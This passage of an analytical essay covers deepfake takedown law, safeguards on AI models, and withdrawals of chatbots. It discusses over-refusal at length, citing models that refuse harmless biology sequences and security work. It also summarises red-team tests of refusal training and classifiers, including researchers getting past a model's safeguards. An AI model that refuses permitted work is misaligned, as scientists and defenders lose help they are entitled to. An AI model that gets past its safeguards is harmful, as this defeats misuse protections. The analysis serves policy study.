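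Payment companies are another narrow point, and some of them also made promises in 2024. If the figures above are right, the apps earned about 25 cents per download, so most users probably pay nothing. Cutting off payments from the minority who do pay could make an app unprofitable while blocking very few transactions. However, sellers might switch to cryptocurrency or advertising, and we can't tell from the 2024 promises how many did.

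### After the image exists

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 mainly targets publication. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to give people a way to request the removal of intimate images shared without their consent. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The law covers real and AI-made images, and the person in the picture doesn't need an account on the platform to request removal.

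The deadline matters less when most of the delay comes before the victim's request. Suppose, with invented figures, that an image gets half of its eventual views in the first day and half of the remainder each day after. If the victim reports the image after one day and the platform uses its full 48 hours, removal prevents only an eighth of the views. Removal within two hours of the report would prevent about 47%. But if the victim takes a week to find the image, even immediate removal prevents less than 1%. The Legal 500 points out that people can hardly discover a deepfake of themselves without uploading their picture to a third-party search tool.

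Platforms can remove later copies of an image faster by hashing, in which software computes a short code from the image and uses it to recognise copies elsewhere. A lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces the platform duties, recommends sharing these codes with other platforms, according to The National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026). Sharing means that one report can protect the victim on many sites. Codes for images of adults go to StopNCII.org, a free service, and codes for images of children go to a similar service, Take It Down.

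Some images fall outside the laws' definitions. According to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026), the Act would likely not cover an ordinary swimsuit photo, and the European ban applies to images of intimate body parts or explicitly sexual acts. The bikini picture of Busch may therefore fall outside both laws, even though it was part of the scandal that prompted one of them. A developer can still program its filter to refuse requests for such images.

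Soon after the duties took effect, the FTC sent warning letters requiring twelve companies that offer nudify tools to set up a removal process. But these companies make the images themselves, and one could fully comply with that requirement while continuing to make them. In September the agency published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), for victims whose images are still online after 48 hours. These steps show that enforcement has begun, but not yet that images come down faster or that fewer people see them.

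The Act also punishes individuals who publish such images. Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now In Full Effect* gives maximum prison terms of two years when the victim is an adult and three when the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish a fake image carries up to 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if the victim is a minor. These penalties don't apply to someone who makes a fake image of an adult and keeps it private. They are most likely to deter a former partner or a classmate, whom the victim can often identify, and least likely to deter a foreign extortion gang. Criminal law hasn't solved the problem, since the abuse has continued even though nearly all US states had already banned intimate deepfakes, but it might be worse without those laws.

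Help for victims acts on the final step, and it matters however the image was made. StopNCII.org and Take It Down are free, but a frightened person may find a commercial service first. In October 2026, the FTC (2026) announced that a federal court had temporarily halted Digital Forensics, a company that promised to identify the criminals behind sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The agency alleges that the company defrauded customers of more than $60 million over three years, according to Money Talks News' *Young Men Were Sextorted*. Customers paid between $1,499 and $20,000 for services that the agency says the company often didn't provide. The company has defended its sales tactics and is contesting the order. The case concerns sextortion in general, not only AI-made images, but it suggests that governments should make the free services easy to find before victims look for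 help.

### Do takedown duties remove lawful images?

Critics of the TAKE IT DOWN Act warn that it may help victims little and, at worst, make online censorship easier. They worry that platforms will remove lawful images because someone complained. Such removals are false positives, which are harmless items that a safeguard treats as dangerous.

The incentives support the critics. A platform risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each image covered by the Act that it fails to remove. WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) explains that removing a lawful image carries no liability if the platform acted in good faith and the image reasonably appeared to be non-consensual. Suppose a platform estimates only a 1% chance that a reported image violates the Act. If the FTC imposed the maximum penalty for every violation, leaving the image up would cost an average of $531, probably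 far more than the post earns. If the FTC pursued only one violation in a hundred, the average would fall to about $5, but deleting the image could still be cheaper than paying someone to examine the complaint.

Removal requests are also difficult to examine properly. According to The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), a valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image and a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. The person doesn't have to prove it. A dishonest complainant could try to remove a news photograph or an adult performer's lawful work, and a moderator with two days to decide may not recognize that the claim is false.

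The law's defenders can reasonably reply that the signature and contact details make anonymous mass complaints harder, and that the protection from liability doesn't extend to removals in bad faith. A platform can also restore a lawful picture that it removed by mistake, but it can't retrieve an abusive one that strangers have already saved. This reply is convincing for most private photographs. It is weaker for a picture of a current event, which may lose most of its value before the platform restores it. The reply also assumes that someone at the platform will look at the case again.

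The size of the problem is unknown. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks companies to publish the number of requests they receive and the shares they accept and reject. Those figures would help, but they could mislead on the point in dispute, since a platform that deletes everything rejects no requests. Independent reviewers could measure the problem better by examining a random sample of removed images and counting those that were lawful.

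### Defending people or restricting the tools

Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defence "where possible". Restrictions on capability encourage workarounds, require central power to enforce, and may remove useful functions along with harmful ones. Defence can work whichever tool the attacker used. The arms manufacturer's staff training and a shared code for a fake image both have this advantage.

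But Curl and Rozenshtein make an exception for nuclear weapons because there is no adequate defence against them, and the strongest case for restricting nudify tools is similar. A company can patch its software, but a schoolgirl can't protect herself from a classmate who has her photograph unless she removes every picture of herself from the internet and persuades her friends to do the same. Everything after the nudify apps in the table begins once someone has made the image or is tempted to. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, argues in a statement reported by StartupCafe that removing content after the harm is far from enough. Curl and Rozenshtein's first factor supports her view, since the harm is fast and hard to reverse.

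Banning a purpose-built nudify app also has unusually small downsides. Honest users lose almost nothing, as is also true when any image tool blocks child sexual abuse material. Some users would turn to open-weight models, but these require more skill and effort, and a teenager acting on impulse may not bother. The law professor Philipp Hacker told Entrevue that he expects the European ban to make such images harder to create, and that he considers this worthwhile in itself.

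The case for a ban is weaker when it covers general tools, which artists, advertisers and film-makers also use. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued to block it. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, condemns both the apps and Grok but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad" and unconstitutional. A lawmaker who accepts both arguments could ban the purpose-built apps, require filters in general tools, and still fund shared codes and free help, since some images will get past any ban. She would need to judge the ban by counting new victims, because a website can remain accessible long after most of its casual users have given up.

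## Whom do safeguards on AI models block by mistake?

A filter on a general AI tool can block honest users along with those who mean harm. Developers filter most strictly where the possible harm is greatest, when a model might help someone plan a biological or cyber attack. The risk there is that the model gives expertise to someone who wants to carry out an attack but lacks the skill. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constitutional Classifiers* that novices usually can't tell good scientific advice from bad, so a model would have to answer most of their questions reliably and in detail to help them much.

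Developers can withhold this help by training the model to refuse, by screening requests and answers with separate programs, or by removing dangerous material from the training data.

### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer gives the model examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining them. The method takes little computing power to run because it needs no second system, but it does little against people who disguise what they want. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried thousands of disguised requests for chemical weapons information on a model protected only by its training. The model blocked 14% of them. In a separate sample of attempts by human testers, training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%.

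People and programs wrote these requests to get past safeguards, so the results don't show how many plainly worded requests the training stops. It may stop most of them.

### Screening requests and answers

A classifier is an AI system that sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. The model may explain high-school chemistry, for example, but may not help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model produces it, and can stop it partway through.

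Anthropic's first version was hard to break but almost unusable, because it would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten of its test questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total, and none found such a method.

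For the next version, Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. The new classifiers blocked over 95% of the disguised requests about chemical weapons. They raised the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a more noticeable increase for chemistry questions. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

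The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of that extra computation by checking in two stages. The first stage tests the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute, and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a more compute-intensive classifier that reads the question and answer together. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

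That rate can't be compared directly with the 0.38%, because the two studies measured different traffic and different rules. Cunningham and colleagues also measured the older design, which refused 0.073%, so the new system cut refusals by about a third. The new system uses only 3.5% as much computation as the older design. It may also be harder to break. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older design's rate they would have found three or four, so luck may explain part of the difference.

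### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Classifiers protect a model only while it runs on the developer's servers. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep open-weight models from learning dangerous biology. They trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some after removing every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

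The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge, and in one format they did no better than guessing. They still lacked this knowledge after O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had failed after retraining on less than a tenth as much text. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, so other safeguards are still needed.

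O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in subjects unrelated to the filtered material. The loss of harmless biology is a more serious concern, because the word list removed over 8% of all documents in the main training phase and would have removed 9.4% in the last phase. A classifier that reviewed those documents judged almost half of them acceptable, which suggests that a word list alone discards a lot of ordinary science. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better filters to remove less harmless material. Their models were also far weaker than frontier models, so both the benefit and the loss could differ at a larger scale.

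A developer can switch off a classifier for a trusted scientist but can't easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial solution for models that stay on the developer's servers. The developer could keep the sensitive material in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Very few people plan biological attacks, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose a hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, 10 of them malicious, and its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Each day it would block about 10,000 harmless requests and at most 10 malicious ones.

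| | Malicious requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9.5 | about 10,000 |
| Answered | 0.5 | about 9,990,000 |

About one in 1,050 blocked requests is malicious. Catching all ten malicious requests would raise that share only to about one in 1,000. Halving the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.05% would help far more, raising the share to about one in 530.

The classifier can still be worthwhile, because a wrongful refusal usually costs little and an attack could cost a lot. If each wrongful refusal wastes $5 of somebody's time, the daily cost is about $50,000, or $5,300 for each malicious request blocked. That is worth paying if each of those requests had more than about one chance in two million of leading to an attack that would cause $10 billion of damage.

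An imperfect classifier may also stop a larger share of attacks than of individual questions, because an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues give an illustration in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6%. Real steps are unlikely to be independent, since a method that works on one question may well work on the next.

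The trade-off gets worse if attackers switch to an open-weight model, or if the wrongful refusals fall on people whose requests are worth more than $5 each. If 1% of requests in the hypothetical service concern biology and all the false positives are among them, an average wrongful refusal rate of 0.1% means that biologists lose one request in ten while other users lose none. Many biologists would find such a tool unusable.

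### What biologists and security defenders lost

When Anthropic released its frontier model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company blocked almost all biology questions, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable model, so users still got an answer, but a weaker one. According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, AI researchers objected as soon as they learned of the rerouting, which also covered chemistry and cybersecurity. Anthropic was promoting the model as a tool for drug discovery at the time.

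In August the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, and in its own tests the new version rerouted about 85% fewer biology questions. People can now ask Fable about their lab results or use it to study for a biology exam. It still won't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that it isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

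These fields are hard to separate from weapons work because the same steps often serve both. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Those who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* argues that developers' practice of refusing first disrupts legitimate research. It quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

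Frustration is evidence of false positives, but it doesn't show how much research people delayed or abandoned. The loss also depends on what Anthropic could otherwise have released, and when. Anthropic says that without the broad filter, it would have held Fable back for weeks or months. If so, biologists lost nothing they would otherwise have had, and users in other fields got the model sooner. If the company could have released it in June with the August classifier, biologists lost two months of better help with everyday questions.

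A system that blocks more honest work is not necessarily safer. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to engage when asked to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins and 38% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% of the toxins but only 7% of the harmless sequences. The difference between these two models on toxins is small enough to be chance, but the difference on harmless sequences is not. The third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not refuse any sequences of either kind. Refusing a sequence doesn't prove that a model recognised the danger.

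Security defenders have a similar complaint. To protect a program, they often need to find its flaws and understand how an attacker would exploit them. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, calls the delays caused by refusals a "safety penalty" and advises organisations to monitor how often their models refuse. Cisco sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but Promptfoo's *Defensive Refusal Bias* summarises a paper that found the same problem in older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and an open-weight Llama model).

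When a safeguard stops a defender from getting help, the harm may fall on someone else, which Graham and Wiener call a risk transfer. For example, if a safeguard keeps a hospital's supplier from finding a flaw, the hospital is left more exposed to attack.

Anthropic has since relaxed its rules to let users search for flaws with the model, though they still may not develop ways to exploit them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because of this change and partly because the classifier is more accurate. Both changes help defenders, but the looser rules also give attackers some help.

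### Fuller access for vetted users

Developers usually remedy this by checking who certain users are and giving them fuller access. Suppose vetted laboratories make 80,000 of the invented service's 100,000 daily biology requests. Exempting them would cut wrongful refusals from 10,000 to 2,000 without letting through more malicious requests, provided that none of the ten malicious requests comes from a vetted laboratory.

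Anthropic tried this on a large scale with Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding security flaws. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organisations access so that they could examine their own software. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. That month, the company invited about 150 more organisations, subject to conditions. OpenAI has likewise reserved the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra for a limited group of users.

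Biologists have had to wait longer. Anthropic has enrolled the first participants in a programme it set up with the US government to let life scientists use its Mythos models. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that writes about AI for the drug industry, describes Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists as invitation-only.

Identity checks can themselves deter or exclude legitimate users. Applicants must reveal who they are and perhaps what they are working on, which a company with a secret drug project may be reluctant to do. A researcher without a well-known employer may find it hard to qualify. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, warns that useful scientific tools could become available only to selected institutions, which would particularly disadvantage scientists in countries such as Brazil. One post can't show how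 often this happens, but the concern is plausible because a Californian company would find it harder to verify a university it doesn't know.

The checks may also miss the most dangerous people. Someone as skilled as the perpetrator of the 2001 anthrax attacks could pass a credential check, so vetting works better against novices than against malicious experts. Developers can partly compensate by continuing to monitor vetted accounts, but this reduces users' privacy further.

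Vetted access can also protect some organisations better than others. A bank in Project Glasswing can use the model to repair its software before criminals have a comparable one, while a small firm outside the project must wait. Other organisations get some of the benefit because many of them use software that the partners maintain, but a small firm's own programs are not checked in this way.

Governments can make the inequality worse. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 offline days after its release, following a US order that restricted the model for foreign nationals. According to the news site DIGIT, Anthropic said the restrictions came after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards. When Anthropic later restored Mythos 5, the more powerful model on which Fable is based, a group of US organisations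 regained access first, with government approval, while other partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting.

Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that security executives and researchers, including some at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, appealed against the restrictions. They argued that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. Anthropic supported them by saying that other companies' models could identify the same flaws, so attackers had alternatives. But Anthropic wanted its model back on sale, and a model that matches Fable at finding a few flaws may still be less useful to an attacker overall.

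Vetting gives developers a lot of power over who may do certain kinds of research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that Anthropic cut off several users in 2026, although it didn't know whether they intended harm. Waiting for proof could be disastrous if they were planning harm. But losing an account by mistake hurts a scientist far more than a single wrongful refusal, so an independent appeal would matter more for account bans.

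### Too many reports for too few maintainers

Finding a software flaw protects people only once someone repairs it. Much of the world's software depends on open-source components, whose code anyone may read and use. Small groups of maintainers, many of them volunteers, look after these components. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 repairs, or about 6%, according to figures copied by the security site Openwall (2026). It knew of repairs to 75 of the 530 serious flaws, or about 14%. The link blog skybrian quotes the figure for serious flaws from Anthropic's progress report, along with the company's admission that some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

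The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of repairs suspicious and objects that Anthropic releases too few details to check its claims. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Many of the reports were probably recent, which would help explain the low number of repairs. The company says that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to repair, but if that average covers only completed repairs, the others will take longer. Independent reviewers could examine a sample of the reports in confidence, which would answer much of Schneier's objection.

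The maintainers' own records show the overload more clearly. OpenSSL, a project that provides encryption for much of the internet, received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and has since received as many as 70 a month. If each took one working day, 70 would occupy more than three engineers full time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*, only 43 of the just over 400 reports OpenSSL received in the past year led to a published security flaw. The rest took about as much expert attention, because it is often harder to show that a flaw can't be exploited than that it can.

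As AI has improved, the problem with AI-written vulnerability reports has shifted from poor quality to high volume. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. Early in 2026, he stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports because so many were AI-written nonsense. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that by October most reports were competent, but they arrived in large numbers and rarely included a fix. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and good ones take longer than bad ones.

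The strain has already closed some of the channels through which people report flaws. According to Volný's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*, curl accepted no security reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* states that Google suspended its rewards for reports on open-source software from 1 October. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey in which maintainers of large projects ranked burnout as their top concern.

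Restricted models can't have caused all of this, since anyone can search for flaws with a public model, and several people often report the same flaw. Opening Mythos to everyone could easily have produced more reports. But vetted access does let a few well-funded organisations create work for volunteers faster than the volunteers can do it. A serious flaw may then wait behind dozens of trivial ones.

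The people who find flaws can take over some of that work. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, an AI system produced 9,791 possible flaws in six projects. Software removed the duplicates and experts checked the rest. The maintainers then received 99 private reports, each with a proposed repair, and had fixed 55 of the problems by mid-November. Wolf and Cochran (2026) state the lesson in their title, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. OpenAI also sends repairs with its findings, and maintainers had accepted 458 of its 661 repairs, according to 24 Ore's *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit*. A developer that grants access to a powerful flaw-finding model could require its partners to check their own findings and send repairs with them.

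## Where do users go when a chatbot is withdrawn from them?

Withdrawing a chatbot can disrupt a user's work or take away what feels like a friend, whereas wrongly refusing a request withholds only one answer. Users in Italy lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and several companies have since barred minors from companion chatbots, which simulate an ongoing personal relationship. People who lose a chatbot can do without it, get around the restriction or move to another product. The withdrawal's effect on the risk it was meant to reduce depends on how many people do each.

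### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority issued an emergency order against OpenAI, and the company switched ChatGPT off for users in Italy. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the model. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision in the same case, lists further grounds, including false information about people and the lack of an age filter on a service meant for users over 13. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns.

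The block created a natural experiment because it suddenly changed conditions for programmers in Italy but not for similar programmers nearby. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared 1,786 Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with 6,407 users in Austria and France. They measured how output changed in Italy after the block and subtracted the change in the other two countries, which removes influences common to all three, such as the approach of Easter.

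Kreitmeir and Raschky reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered. The figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download, and only users who named an employer or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the block lowered that by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity and the amount of code they submitted did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users who named no organisation. The researchers made eight such comparisons for those two days. If the eight were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance of at least one "significant" result by luck.

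There is firmer evidence that people tried to get around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user in Milan appear to be in Paris. On the first working day after the block, Italian Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 0-to-100 index, compared with an estimate based on other EU countries. The average rise over the week was 21 points. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from. The number of Italians using its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9% that week, though ordinary Tor use barely changed. These figures don't measure how many people got back to ChatGPT. Those who did were still giving OpenAI their data, so the block did not protect their privacy.

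### The later studies disagree

Kreitmeir and Raschky soon withdrew their headline result and replaced the first paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which studied more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison group. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output over the first four working days. Italians did close fewer "issues" (the bug reports and requests attached to a project), a fall equal to about a third of the average rate.

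Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to record some output on the first two business days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have given beginners wrong answers that they didn't notice at first and then spent hours correcting, or it may have distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not test either explanation because they had no data on what people used ChatGPT for.

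Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it. Output in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block. Among the newest quarter of users it fell by 15.2%, and it had not fully recovered four weeks after access returned. More experienced users showed no significant loss of output.

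Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's short window, but this can't be the whole explanation. They estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week alone, when Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall fall. The studies also used different comparison countries, definitions of a beginner and measures of activity. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted actions, so a beginner who worked on more days but did less on each could appear as a gain in one study and a loss in the other.

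Programmers could also have switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant that stayed available in Italy. If many had, output should have fallen less in the programming languages Copilot supports. It fell by 5.2% in projects using those languages and by 8.5% in the others. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that there was no substantial switching, since a difference of this size could easily be chance. However, some switching would also produce a difference in this direction.

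They also tried to rule out VPN use by looking only at the first week, when they assumed few people would have a VPN. That assumption looks doubtful, because searches for VPNs peaked on the first working day. If many Italians in the sample still had access to ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it was larger than 6.4%.

Investors seem to have expected losses well beyond programming. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9% during the block, with the largest effect on small and new companies. But share prices reflect expectations about the future, including the fear of further bans, so the 9% gap doesn't measure the cost of four weeks without ChatGPT.

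All these studies measure the block's negative effects, and none measures its benefits for privacy or children. The block did lead to new obligations for OpenAI. Garante Privacy required it to ask new users their age at once and to have an age verification system in place by 30 September 2023, which would exclude children under 13 and older minors without parental consent. The authority later fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to verify ages. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026, almost entirely on a procedural point.

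### How a companion chatbot might harm a teenager

By then the debate about children had moved from chatbots' unsuitable answers to the relationships children formed with them. On Character.AI, the best-known companion service, more than 20 million users had created over 10 million characters to talk to. According to bereaved parents and other critics, the risk starts with long, emotional conversations. The teenager comes to depend on the chatbot and confides less in other people. They say that when the teenager becomes suicidal, the chatbot keeps the conversation going and doesn't direct them to help.

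Surveys disagree about how many teenagers turn to chatbots for emotional support. Hinduja (2026), in *AI Is Not Social Media. New Child Safety Laws Should Reflect That*, reports from his own national study that 60% of teenagers who use conversational AI turn to it for friendship and 49% for emotional support. A Pew survey put the figure for emotional support or advice at only 12%, according to Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*. The wording of the questions may explain much of the gap, since a teenager can complain to a chatbot about a bad day without calling that emotional support.

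Evidence of dependence comes mostly from what people say about themselves or their children. *What Parents Can See* (2026) compares Reddit posts by parents and teenagers. Parents describe children secretly chatting when they should be asleep, and blame apps that are always available and never in a bad mood. Teenagers describe friendship with the chatbots, and often add that they have no friends offline. Chatbots may make teenagers lonely, but lonely teenagers also have more reason to talk to chatbots, and these accounts don't show which came first.

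The chatbot's failure to respond to a crisis is the best documented step, because the conversations leave a written record. *Inside the Race to Protect Children from AI* (Mackie, 2026) describes Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who told a chatbot about her suicidal feelings 55 times. It offered her encouragement but never directed her to crisis support, and she died by suicide. Her parents are among at least six families suing Character.AI. Such cases show that a chatbot can miss an obvious chance to help, but they don't show how many of these deaths would have happened without the chatbot.

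There is also no official count of the children harmed. According to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure covers users of all ages and doesn't measure whether the chatbot made them better or worse, but it does show that a crisis response matters in general assistants as well as companion apps.

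### What happened after Character.AI's ban

In October 2025, after several lawsuits, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company first limited them to two hours a day and then reduced the limit. It planned to let them keep making videos, stories and streams with the characters.

No public count shows how many of these teenagers stopped using companions, gave a false age or moved to another app. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) calls the service's age rules weakly enforced and mentions anecdotes of young people still getting in. But the researchers collected their data between July 2024 and March 2025, so they could not measure the ban's effect. Meta closed one obvious alternative in early 2026 when it withdrew its AI characters from teenagers, but it kept its general AI assistant open to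 them.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from Australia's ban on social media for under-16s. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports "no statistically significant change" in children's use of AI chatbots. This is only weak evidence against a mass move from social media to chatbots, because the ban kept few children off social media and so gave few of them a reason to look for a replacement. A teenager who has lost a chatbot companion may also want a new one more than a teenager who has lost Instagram would.

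We know more about what the teenagers lost than about where they went. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* analysed 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds in Character.AI's official online community, and 59% of these teenagers had created their own characters. Some used "comfort bots" to calm down before a test, while others wrote long stories with bots, including one three-book saga. The sample consists of enthusiasts who joined a fan community, so it probably overstates how creative the average user was.

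### Distress when a companion disappears

Withdrawing a companion could cause the kind of harm that the ban was meant to prevent. Before the ban took effect, Jodi Halpern, a professor of bioethics at Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might harm themselves when they lost their chatbots, and asked California to issue a public service announcement. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenage safety, announced the change widely and given users lists of other teen forums and mental health resources.

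Many teenagers were still upset. Dr. Web's *Teens weinen tagelang um ihre KI-Freunde*, a German summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes a 13-year-old who mourned losing her memories with her bots. A 16-year-old in Ontario had been spending five to eight hours a day with his. The company let teenagers download their chats and say goodbye, and gave the heaviest users a longer transition of one hour a day. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported limits on sexual content for minors but felt that a sudden, total restriction took away a way of coping. They wanted time to adjust and something to replace what they had lost.

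Adults react similarly. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days after an outcry, and retired it there in February 2026. Some of those who protested said they had lost a friend, and they did not see the newer, more capable model in the same app as a substitute.

China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, caused a larger disruption. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the rules forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their companion apps, and that users were grieving. Some suspected that the government's real aim was to raise the birth rate.

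These reports show that the distress is real, but not how many users felt it, how long it lasted or whether anyone came to serious harm. People who delete the app without much distress rarely talk to journalists, and nobody has published figures on self-harm among Character.AI's former users before and after the ban. Defenders of a ban can also argue that grief over a chatbot is a sign of the dependence they want to prevent, and that the grief will be worse if the relationship lasts another two years. This is a good argument for stopping new users from becoming attached, but for users who already are, it supports a gradual withdrawal more than an abrupt one.

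### Checking everybody's age

A service can exclude minors only if it can recognise them, which means checking adults as well. Character.AI planned to use its own age tool and outside services such as Persona, and to ask for a face scan or government ID when those were not enough, according to TechBriefly's *Character.AI to end chatbot access for users under 18* (2025). OpenAI tries to avoid asking every ChatGPT user for proof of age by using a system that estimates from account details and behaviour whether someone is under 18. It applies the teenage settings when the estimate is uncertain. Adults wrongly given those settings can regain full access by verifying their age, for example with a selfie.

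Meta also overrules users who say they are adults if its software flags them as minors, according to The Decoder's *Meta shuts down AI character access for minors*. Neither company's error rate for adults is public. As with the filters on biology questions, even a low rate would affect many people because there are so many adult users. Misclassified adults must either accept a restricted product or give up more personal data.

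Some American lawmakers would remove that choice. The House version of the GUARD Act would freeze every existing chatbot account until its user supplied verifiable age data, and would ban minors from AI companions. The version that a Senate committee approved in April 2026 requires age checks only for companions, but Hinduja argues that its definition of a companion is still too broad. Companies would have to encrypt the age data, collect no more than necessary and never sell it, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*.

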